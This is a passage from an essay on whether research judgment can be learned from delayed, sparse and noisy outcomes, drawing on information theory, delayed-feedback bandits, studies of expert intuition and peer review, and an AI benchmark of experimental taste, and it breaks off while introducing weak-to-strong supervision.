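At a correlation of 0.2, labels are right about 56.4% of the time and carry 0.012 bits each. Labels that are right 80% of the time carry 0.28 bits, about 23 times as much. When accuracy is close to 50%, the information per label is proportional to the square of the margin over chance, so a learner needs four times as many labels if the margin is halved.

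The review scores and early citations from earlier sections can serve as labels for which of two papers will have more citations later. Converting their correlations gives these approximate figures:

| Early signal | Pairwise accuracy | Bits per label | Labels per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review score, accepted NeurIPS 2014 papers | 52% | 0.0007 | 1,400 |
| Review score, rejected NeurIPS 2014 papers | 57% | 0.014 | 70 |
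| Citations in the publication year, ACL 2016 papers | 63% | 0.05 | 20 |
| Citations one year later | 72% | 0.15 | 7 |
| Citations three years after publication | 81% | 0.29 | 3 |

Waiting three years therefore makes a citation label nearly six times as informative. A learner with many papers might still prefer early labels, since six times as many would carry about the same information without the wait. But this works only if the errors in the early labels are independent. If early citation counts are systematically too low for novel work, as the evidence on short citation windows suggests, the extra labels will have the same bias.

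Successes and failures carry information, but little of it is about how to choose. Patel's essay *bits per sample* points out that a pass-or-fail result can give a learner the most information when both results are equally likely, and very little when success is rare. The result carries at most 0.47 bits when the success rate is 10%, and at most 0.011 bits when it is one in a thousand. Most of that information is about whether the particular project worked. A learner might consider it equally likely that its method succeeds 15% of the time or 10% of the time. One project then gives it only about 0.004 bits about the method, so it needs roughly 240 projects to collect one bit.

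Patel adds that people learn much more from an episode than its final result. An entrepreneur whose company fails has still learned about customers, hiring and pricing. A researcher finds out during a project which tools broke and which assumptions were wrong. This helps a great deal with experimental taste but probably less with strategic taste, because a researcher can learn why a method failed without learning whether the problem was worth solving.

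A few bits of feedback can also be enough for a learner that already knows a lot. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on language models. A model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and then get a single bit, success or failure, yet it can improve noticeably in as few as ten training steps. According to the essay, this is possible because those bits are about exactly the task the developers care about, and because earlier training on text taught the model most of the skill, so it needs only a small change.

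If so, a model that has read the research literature might need far fewer outcomes than a beginner to improve its taste. But the essay assumes that the reward correctly measures the goal, which is hard to achieve when the goal is long-run value. It also accepts that a few bits can't teach a skill from scratch, so the argument applies only if the literature has already taught the model most of what good taste requires.

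### When a few projects hold much of the value

The calculations so far treat all successes as equally valuable. A learner who cares about total value has to estimate the average value of a project, which a few enormous successes can dominate. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project's value exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. At α = 1.5, the best 1% of projects produce about 22% of all the value. Someone who completes 20 projects has an 82% chance of having none in that top 1%, and will then probably underestimate the average value of projects chosen their way. If they do have one, they will probably overestimate it.

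With ordinary noise, the error of an average shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. The error shrinks much more slowly when the noise has heavy tails, as Taleb (2018) explains in *How Much Data Do You Need?* For a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, it eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). At α = 1.5 that is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times instead of 100. Progress is even slower in small samples, where Taleb's figures for the first 30 to 100 observations imply that halving the error takes between 13 and 15 times the data.

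A better way of averaging doesn't solve the problem. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) cites a proof that, for distributions this heavy-tailed, no estimator can substantially beat this rate in the worst case. A learner who knew the exact shape of the distribution could do better, but nobody knows the shape for research outcomes. Comparing typical projects instead of averages avoids most of the noise, but it ignores the rare projects that matter most.

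One advantage of heavy tails is that an enormous success is easy to notice. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied how a company should divide a fixed number of users among tests of new ideas. If the tails are thin, it should run a few large tests, because small ones are too noisy to affect its decision. If they are heavy enough, it should run many small tests, because even a small test can reveal a huge improvement. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), used about 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate a tail exponent between 1 and 2, and concluded that Bing should test more ideas with fewer users each.

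For research, this favours many small pilot studies over a few thorough ones, provided that a brilliant direction looks unusually good in a pilot. Some brilliant directions don't stand out that early. A small test of Anderson's microscopy method in 1951, for example, would not have revealed its later importance.

### What delay costs

Computer scientists study learning from delayed outcomes with a model called a bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the option it picked. Its regret is the total reward it would have got by always picking the single best option, minus the total it got. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of choices it makes, so its average regret per choice approaches zero.

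Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how delay affects regret in two settings. In a stable setting, each option's rewards always come from the same distribution. In an adversarial setting, the rewards can change in any way, including the worst way for the learner.

In the stable setting, delay adds to regret. The learner can store outcomes as they arrive, in a separate queue for each option, and use them whenever it needs one. Their order doesn't matter, because an old outcome is as informative as a new one. Joulani and colleagues showed that the extra regret is at most the sum, over the options, of

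(how much worse the option is than the best) × (the most outcomes it ever has outstanding).

If the learner is choosing between the two methods with success rates of 15% and 10%, and never has more than 100 projects awaiting outcomes, the delay reduces the number of successes by at most 0.05 × 100 = 5. This limit is the same whether the learner runs a thousand projects or a million.

Delay matters even less for a single researcher. If outcomes take ten years and a project takes two, only about five projects are awaiting outcomes at any time, so the researcher misses at most a quarter of a success over a whole career because of the delay. The bigger problem is the small number of projects, since even with immediate outcomes the researcher would have 20 instead of 1,370.

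In the adversarial setting, delay multiplies regret. An old outcome may be irrelevant to the present, so the learner can't safely reuse it. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learning algorithm and give each new choice to a copy that isn't waiting for an outcome. With 99 outcomes outstanding, this takes 100 copies, each of which learns from about a hundredth of the data. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices, the bound on total regret becomes ten times as large.

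Joulani and colleagues did not prove that delay must increase a bandit learner's regret this much. In *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) give the best possible regret in the adversarial setting as about √(KT) + √D, where K is the number of options, T is the number of choices and D is the total delay across all choices. Delay adds a separate term here too, but the term keeps growing because every new choice adds to the total delay. With two options and a constant delay of 99 rounds, the sum is about eight times what it would be without delay, so the practical conclusion hardly changes. Research lies somewhere between the two settings, because the value of ideas changes with hardware and fashion, but not in order to thwart the learner.

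Nobody runs exactly the same project twice, which is another difference from slot machines, so a learner has to generalise from features that projects share, such as topic or method. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) studies options whose rewards depend on shared features and finds that, in a stable setting, the effect of delay on regret is still only additive.

A learner can make up for much of the delay by running many choices at once. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) studies learners that choose in a few large batches and see outcomes only at the end of each batch. In a stable setting, a handful of batches is nearly as good as learning after every choice. For a million choices, the paper's formula gives two batches a worst-case regret about 10 times that of learning after every choice, three batches 2.7 times and four batches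 1.6 times, leaving out logarithmic factors. The number of batches needed grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of choices.

So delay alone doesn't prevent learning if the learner can afford enough parallel projects. A funder that started all 1,370 two-year projects at once would have its answer in two years, but it would have to pay for all of them, including the half chosen by the worse method. Parallel work also can't shorten the wait for the first outcome. If the outcome of interest is a project's influence after 20 years, a learner starting today gets no feedback until then, unless it can use choices that other people made 20 years ago.

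### Learning from everyone's outcomes

A research field makes thousands of choices a year, and their outcomes are partly public, so in principle everyone can benefit from sharing them. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) analyses a network of learners that face the same adversarial problem and share their results after a delay. With 100 options and many learners who all receive each other's results one step late, the bound on each learner's regret is about a third of the bound for a lone learner, ignoring constant factors.

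An AI system can train on nearly all of the record, of which people can read only a small part. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* used 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from a collection of 2.1 million. Training raised the accuracy of its larger judge model at picking the more-cited paper from 69.7% to 82.7%, and the trained model scored 83.1% on pairs from 2025, after the training period. These scores are higher than they would be for randomly chosen pairs, because one paper in each pair had significantly more citations than the other.

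Other projects pool the results of experiments instead of citations. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* trained a system on 6,000 pairs of research ideas. The system picked the idea that worked better in 64.4% of language-processing pairs, far more often than the human experts it was compared with. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 such pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Any of these collections contains hundreds of times more outcomes than one researcher's career provides. But the number of outcomes in a pooled record overstates how much a learner can learn from it.

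A learner gets less information from correlated outcomes than from the same number of independent ones. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n of them are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes for estimating an average. At ρ = 0.05, a thousand outcomes are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to no more than 20, because averaging doesn't remove the variation they share. Thousands of neural network papers succeeded in the 2010s, but they all benefited from the same faster chips and larger datasets. As evidence about whether unfashionable methods are a good bet, they may be closer to one outcome than to thousands. Comparing papers from the same field and year removes influences that affect them equally, but not those that favour one kind of work over another.

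Failures are also missing from the record. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation in which researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites the same study's finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. Machine learning has this problem too. In a review of 82 papers that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

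Unpublished failures make every method look better, but they change which method looks best only if one method's failures are published less often than another's. Suppose researchers publish all their successes but only a third of their failures. The 15% and 10% methods will then seem to succeed 35% and 25% of the time, which is still the right order. But if researchers who use the worse method publish only a fifth of their failures, it will seem to succeed 36% of the time and look like the better method.

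Lee argues that experienced researchers are valuable partly because they remember their failures and tell others about them in conversation. A model trained only on papers misses these conversations. But a laboratory that uses automated researchers can log every failed run, and there is some evidence that such logs would be useful. Lee cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions.

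The options that nobody pursued are harder to recover. Published papers rarely mention what else their authors considered, so a learner can't list the alternatives. If a learner could see the outcome of every option after each choice, its regret would grow in proportion to √(T ln K) instead of √(KT). With 100 options, that is about a fifth as much. Pooling supplies some of the missing outcomes when another group tries what the first one turned down, although that group may differ in skill and budget. It doesn't help with ideas that the whole field rejected, because the record contains no evidence about whether rejecting them was right.

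## When experience produces reliable intuition

People can learn the wrong lesson from even a very large record of outcomes if the outcomes are misleading. Psychologists have studied this problem in doctors, firefighters, stockbrokers and other professionals who rely on intuition, and they largely agree about when experience makes intuition reliable.

The terms "kind" and "wicked" come from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and missing or biased in a wicked one, as the education blog Learning Spy explains in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop and soon finds out whether a forecast was right.

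His most striking example of a wicked environment is a hospital ward in the early 20th century, where a physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, but did not wash his hands between patients and so gave them the disease. The feedback he got was fairly quick, plentiful and nearly always confirmed his hunch, so feedback in a wicked environment need not be slow or noisy.

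In 2015 Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer generalized the idea in a paper whose abstract the engineer Marc Brooker quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). They distinguish the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they use it. The environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they don't. So to tell whether someone's experience is a good guide, one should compare the cases they learned from with the cases they now have to judge.

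Researchers choosing among ten ideas need to know how each would turn out, but the cases they have learned from are a poor match for that choice. Those cases are finished projects, mostly their own or published ones. Their own projects leave out the ideas they turned down, published projects leave out most failures, and old projects may reflect what the field needed ten years ago. More cases of the same kind would not fill any of these gaps.

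### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of intuition. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet the feeling of certainty remained. Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually considered only one course of action and were usually right. The two expected to disagree when they compared their views, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition:

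1. *Regular cues.* Something people can notice at the time must have a stable relationship with what happens later.
2. *Adequate opportunity to learn them.* People need long practice, with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

Both conditions follow from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as nothing more than recognition. A chess master sees a good move because the position resembles some of the 50,000 to 100,000 patterns stored in memory. Recognition fails if no pattern exists or if the player has seen too few games to have learned it.

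Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a stock's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it. Experts who make long-term political forecasts also fail it. In Philip Tetlock's 15-year study, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

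Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, physicists and mathematicians, but poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and people who select staff. Choosing research projects looks more like college admissions than physics. Admissions officers also predict several years of development from a written application, and they rarely learn what became of the applicants they rejected.

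The first condition doesn't require certainty. Poker involves a lot of luck, but good bets win more often in the long run, and players can learn to recognise them. So the large share of luck in research outcomes does not by itself rule out skilled intuition. That intuition depends on whether good choices look different from bad ones in advance, and whether a researcher sees enough outcomes to learn the difference.

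### The four levels of research decision

| Level | Are there regular cues? | Is there adequate opportunity to learn them? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Yes. A learning rate that is too high fails in a recognisable way | Yes, with many outcomes a week |
| Experiment | Usually, though chance can hide small effects | Usually, except for the largest training runs |
| Project | Some, but weak | Poor: about 20 outcomes in a career, many of them ambiguous |
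| Multi-year agenda | Unknown | Almost none: a few outcomes at most, some of them after retirement |

Grant reviewers' scores correlate weakly with later citations, so reviewers can see some useful cues about a project before the work starts. The second condition is the main obstacle at the project level, though pooling everyone's projects might overcome it.

Research agendas may not meet even the first condition. Anderson's method for preparing microscope specimens became important because of an instrument that was not yet practical when he published the method. If most agendas succeed for reasons like that, their value is about as predictable as a stock price, and neither people nor machines could learn to recognise the good ones. If there are regular cues that people see too rarely to learn, a learner with more data could do much better. Either possibility would explain people's poor record,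 so we can't use that record to tell which is right.

Statistical methods have an advantage over human judgment when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein describe an analysis of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgments with simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. Statistical methods are better at detecting weak relationships, and they are consistent, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days.

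But a formula also needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and fairly stable conditions. Citations are an only partly reliable measure of success, and conditions may drift over time.

### When funding makes the choice look good

In 1978 Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn explained how people can stay confident in a judgment that has no value. One reason is that acting on a judgment often changes the outcome that is supposed to test it.

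Suppose a panel funds 100 of 200 proposals. Its members believe they are choosing carefully, but their choices are no better than random. A project succeeds 20% of the time without the panel's money, perhaps because the applicants carry out a smaller version, and 40% of the time with it. The panel will then see about 40 successes among the projects it funded and, if it checks, about 20 among those it rejected, so its choices will appear to be twice as good. Among pairs of one funded and one rejected project in which exactly one succeeded, the funded project would be the success 73% of the time, even though the panel's real pairwise accuracy is 50%.

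A skilled panel whose funding made no difference could produce exactly the same figures. More proposals wouldn't help tell the two panels apart, because the proportions would stay the same. The only way to distinguish them is to break the link between choice and funding, for example by funding a random sample of the rejected proposals. If those also succeed 40% of the time, the panel had no skill.

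A similar problem occurs with real grants. If a Dutch grant panel had judged itself by its winners' later grants, it would have looked skilled even near the funding cutoff, where its choices were largely luck. Laboratory leaders who give the most computing power to their favourite ideas can misjudge their own skill in the same way.

### The hot-stove effect

Mark Twain said that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, use this "hot-stove effect" to explain why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and change. Learners return to options that went well and avoid those that went badly, so they learn least about the options they dislike.

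Suppose an option yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0. A learner tries it once, tries it again only if the first result was good, and then estimates its value as the average of the results.

| First result | Second result | Probability | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Not tried | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |

The average final belief is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 = −0.25. Every result was an unbiased draw from the option, and the learner averaged the results correctly. The error arises because the learner stops after a bad first result and never corrects the low estimate, but tries again after a good one and may correct the high estimate.

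If the learner could choose a safe option that always yields 0, they would on average rate it above the risky one, even though the two are equally good. They would look risk-averse without disliking risk. In research, this effect biases people against unfamiliar topics and difficult methods, where a first attempt can easily fail for reasons unrelated to the value of the idea.

The bias also appears when learners choose an option less often after a bad result but don't give it up completely, as Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. If the learner above makes one more attempt after a failure and three more after a success, the average belief is still negative, at −0.125.

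Sharing the raw results would remove the bias here. Four learners whose experiences match the probabilities in the table make six attempts in total, of which three score +1 and three score −1. The average over attempts is 0, but the average over the learners' opinions is −0.25. An AI system trained on complete experimental logs could therefore reach a fairer view of a topic than one trained on experienced researchers' opinions of it.

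The published record would make the option look better than it is, even though researchers' own opinions of it would be too pessimistic. If the two learners who failed on their first try publish nothing and the other two each publish both of their results, the record contains three successes and one failure, with an average of +0.5.

### Whether reviewers improve with practice

Years of peer reviewing do not necessarily improve research judgment. Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch studied nearly 15,000 reviews by 1,500 reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1994 to 2008. The journal's editors rate every review from 1 to 5. *That Certain Age* (Davis, 2011) reports their finding that a reviewer's rating fell by about 0.04 points a year on average, and that 92% of reviewers got worse. The journal's average rating stayed level only because new reviewers scored higher than the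 ones who left.

The decline is small. At the average rate, a reviewer's score would take more than 12 years to fall by half a point, which Callaham considers the smallest change an editor would notice, according to Science News' *Peer review*. He and McCulloch suggest that reviewers' abilities decline with age or that reviewers lose motivation as more rewarding work competes for their time. Davis finds loss of motivation more convincing, and it does seem the better explanation for a trend that affected nearly everyone within 14 years.

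The ratings also measure how useful a review was to the editor and authors. Commenters on Davis's article pointed out that a senior researcher who correctly dismisses a bad paper in two lines would get a low score. The study therefore shows that practice did not make reviews more helpful, but not whether reviewers became better at recognising good research.

Other signs of experience are no better as a guide. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with the ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Most background factors, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict who wrote good reviews.

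*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four randomised trials involving 616 reviewers and found that training through workshops, feedback and mentoring had no effect on review quality. The estimate is uncertain because the trials differed a good deal.

This is roughly what the second condition predicts. The reviewers in Callaham and McCulloch's data wrote about ten reviews each over as many as 14 years. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) observe in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* that most journals give reviewers minimal feedback, long after they have finished thinking about the paper. Their own journal sends reviewers the other reviews and the editor's decision. Reviewers can then see whether they agreed with their colleagues, but agreement is at best a noisy indication of whether they were right. Reviewing is therefore a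 weak test of whether people can learn research judgment, because hardly any reviewers have had good feedback.

### Learning from delayed outcomes in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can vary the feedback while keeping the task the same. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) had people run a simulated service company. An early report, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, describes one version in which 249 participants set pay and working practices over 24 simulated quarters. They played four practice rounds before choosing a final strategy. Keeping labour costs low brought quick profits. Investing in skilled staff lost money at first but was 50% more profitable in the end.

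Longer delays pushed participants towards the cheap strategy. When delays were short, adding noise also reduced performance, by a little under half as much as lengthening the delays did. When delays were long, noise made hardly any further difference, apparently because participants were already learning so little from their results.

Rahmandad and Gary also tested experienced managers, who were more confident in their existing beliefs than other participants and did worse when the task didn't match those beliefs. The same could happen to an experienced researcher who moves into a new field, or whose own field changes. For any researcher, the equivalent of the cheap strategy would be a series of safe papers that are quickly accepted.

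In earlier experiments, people generally handled delay badly. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) describes studies in which people controlling a changing system often did worse than simple rules of thumb, especially when their decisions had delayed or indirect effects. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) asked people to manage a factory's production and inventory. They did worse when their decisions had stronger effects on later conditions, but Diehl could not show that the length of the delay mattered.

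Noise also makes learning difficult. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued that people look for rules that always work. When a rule that is right 70% of the time fails once or twice, they tend to drop it and look for another. If they don't find a perfect rule, they may decide that the outcomes are random. Someone who learns this way would find it hard to acquire research taste from outcomes, since even an excellent rule for choosing projects will often fail.

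These experiments lasted hours at most, and the participants had no mentors, colleagues or literature. They show how people handle bad feedback on their own, which is a worse position than most researchers are in.

### Ways to learn without waiting for outcomes

Mentors can pass on judgment without making a student wait for outcomes. Some experts can even pass on knowledge they can't put into words. When researchers first asked the nurses how they recognised infected babies, the nurses couldn't explain it. The researchers then went through particular cases with them and identified a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a training programme that hospitals have used widely. If research taste partly consists of recognising such cues, good researchers' inability to state their rules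 may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

The nurses' cues were worth teaching because blood tests had shown that the nurses were right. No such test exists for a senior researcher's views about which agendas matter. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. A mentor who learned the wrong lessons in a wicked environment may confidently teach them to students.

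Mentoring also has to be fairly intensive. Houry and colleagues randomly assigned some new reviewers to discuss their first three reviews with one of the journal's best reviewers. The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.4 for 22 others. They had contact with their mentors only 2.6 times on average, and the trial was too small to rule out a benefit of half a point.

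A more thorough programme had better results. Love, Way and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Mentored Peer-Review Program on the Sponsoring Journal*, studied trainees who worked with the directors of their training programmes for a year or two and reviewed papers jointly with them. These joint reviews averaged 4.13, against 3.33 for ordinary faculty reviewers. When graduates of the programme later reviewed alone, they averaged 3.61, not significantly different from the faculty average, so much of the advantage came from having the mentor there. Still, these beginners had reached the level of established reviewers within a few years. However, only 21 of 60 graduates went on to review for the journal, and they were probably the keenest.

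Another reply is that research taste doesn't have to be reliable everywhere to be useful. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are expert at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, are good at checking unpaid bills but may be much worse at noticing fraud. A researcher may likewise be excellent at judging whether a project is feasible but poor at judging whether anyone will care about the result.

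One of their examples fits the choice of research problems especially well. A financial analyst may be good at predicting which companies will prosper but not at telling whether their shares are underpriced, which also depends on what other investors already believe. Similarly, many researchers can recognise an important problem, but choosing well also requires judging whether too few people are working on it, and they may get very little feedback about that.

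The danger of fractionated expertise is that people carry confidence from the parts of their work they do well into parts where they lack skill. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get ample feedback on their short-term judgments but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term failures. Years of success at designing experiments could make a researcher overconfident about choosing a research agenda. An AI system that learned mostly from short experiments might have the same problem.

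One possible advantage of machine learners over people is that someone can show them what would have happened to the options they rejected. Running the rejected options with the same budget and effort as the chosen ones would correct both errors worked through above. The unskilled panel would find that its rejections do just as well as its choices, and the unlucky learner would get a second result. Only a sample needs to be run. If a panel's choices would succeed 40% of the time and its rejections 20%, running about 80 of each with equal funding would usually be enough to show the difference.

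For settings and small experiments, 80 extra runs can cost very little. A large agency or company could fund 80 rejected projects for two years each, though it would be expensive. No organisation could fund 80 rejected agendas, and even if one could, the agendas' value would depend partly on whether other researchers took them up.

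## How much feedback machine learning research gives

A machine learning researcher can test more settings and run more small experiments in a month than a drug developer can run clinical trials in a career. Whether this makes research taste easier to learn depends on what the quick results measure.

### Waits in four fields

The largest machine learning training runs take months, but small experiments give results within hours. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used models so small that each training run took less than two hours.

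In drug development, the decisive result comes from clinical trials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that these trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. The path from discovery to approval usually takes ten years or more. Experimental physics can be slower still when a question needs a new machine. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, the first collisions came in 2009, and physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, 48 years after theorists predicted it. Most physics experiments are much smaller and faster.

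Feedback in mathematics can be very fast or very slow. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, shows almost immediately whether the proof is correct. Finding proofs has become quick too. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), an AI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. But a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving, and it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

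| Field | Result | Wait | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Score of a small training run | Under two hours | Whether the method works at scale, and whether the problem matters |
| Drug development | Clinical trial | Years | Whether a different drug would have been a better bet |
| Experimental physics | Discovery at a new collider | 18 years from approval to the Higgs boson | Which machine to build next |
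| Mathematics | Computer check of a formal proof | Almost none | Whether the theorem matters |

A small training run produces a score the same day, but that score is a much less direct measure of the research's long-run value than a clinical trial's result is. The trial is slow, but it measures something close to what everyone wants, which is whether patients get better.

### What TasteVal measures

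TasteVal, the benchmark of experimental taste that Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, tests how well a researcher uses quick results. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts.

The benchmark separates experimental taste from programming skill by dividing the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, the model or person under test, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports back. The Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model, and the Researcher never sees the code.

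Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia processor, and must finish within 120 hours of real time. The processor runs one experiment at a time, and only the time it spends running them counts toward the 40 hours. After an experiment, the Researcher sees its score on a validation set. The final result is the score on a separate test set, which the Researcher can't see.

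Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

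compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed) / (computing time the model needed)

Both times measure how long an attempt took to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely finish with equal scores, so the comparison uses the lower final score. Suppose a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final result after 40 hours scores 1. If a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Its performance multiplier, which ignores how long it took, is 1.5.

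The compute multiplier was 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023, and 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, so the expert needed just under three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. The models were also much cheaper. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the processor, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

### Two different growth rates

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before then. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

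The two rates can both be right because scores usually rise quickly at first and then flatten. At the current rates, three months of progress doubles the compute multiplier but raises the final score by only about 15%. This would happen if the second half of a 40-hour attempt improves the score by about 15%, because a model that is 15% better would then reach the old final score in half the time.

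This also makes the acceleration harder to interpret. Once models are near the experts' level, where the curves are flatter, a small gain in score can save a great deal of computing time. Part of the acceleration could come from the shape of the curves instead of faster improvement in judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce such distortions by comparing each model with a reference from about the same time, but this doesn't remove the effect of flat curves. The compute multiplier is the relevant measure for someone who wants the same result sooner, while the slower trend is probably the better guide for someone who wants a result nobody has had before.

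### How much the score helps

TasteVal's feedback is quick and has unusually little noise. To measure the noise, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew an experiment's true average score would miss the actual score by about a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. The real noise is somewhat larger, because this estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might write the same experiment. Conference reviewers' scores are much noisier, since individual opinion accounts for about half of their variation even after calibration.

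Results this regular should be learnable, and models are getting better at predicting them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that noise allows. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing time to get it.

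To see how much the models depended on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn also made "messy" versions of four tasks. In these, the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed, but not how it worked, and got no validation data. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had done the normal versions. Still, the estimates suggest that losing a clear score cuts a model's compute multiplier by about half.

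Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those scores often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing what to measure is also part of research taste, but in the normal version of TasteVal that choice is already made for the Researcher.

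Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 final submissions and found that the better ones mostly combined published methods, sometimes with a modification. None of these contained a major component that was absent from the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% were combinations, 20% were tuned versions of existing recipes and 8% were modifications. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for inventing a new method to be worthwhile.

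Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose easily verified tasks with quick feedback, so the results may overstate how well models would do in frontier research. Each task also fixes the research problem in advance. If models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, then applying the three-month doubling time to research taste as a whole will overestimate how fast it improves.

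### An alignment problem with a score

Wen and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked on a problem whose solution could matter outside a benchmark. In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher),

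where each term is an accuracy on held-out data. A result of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

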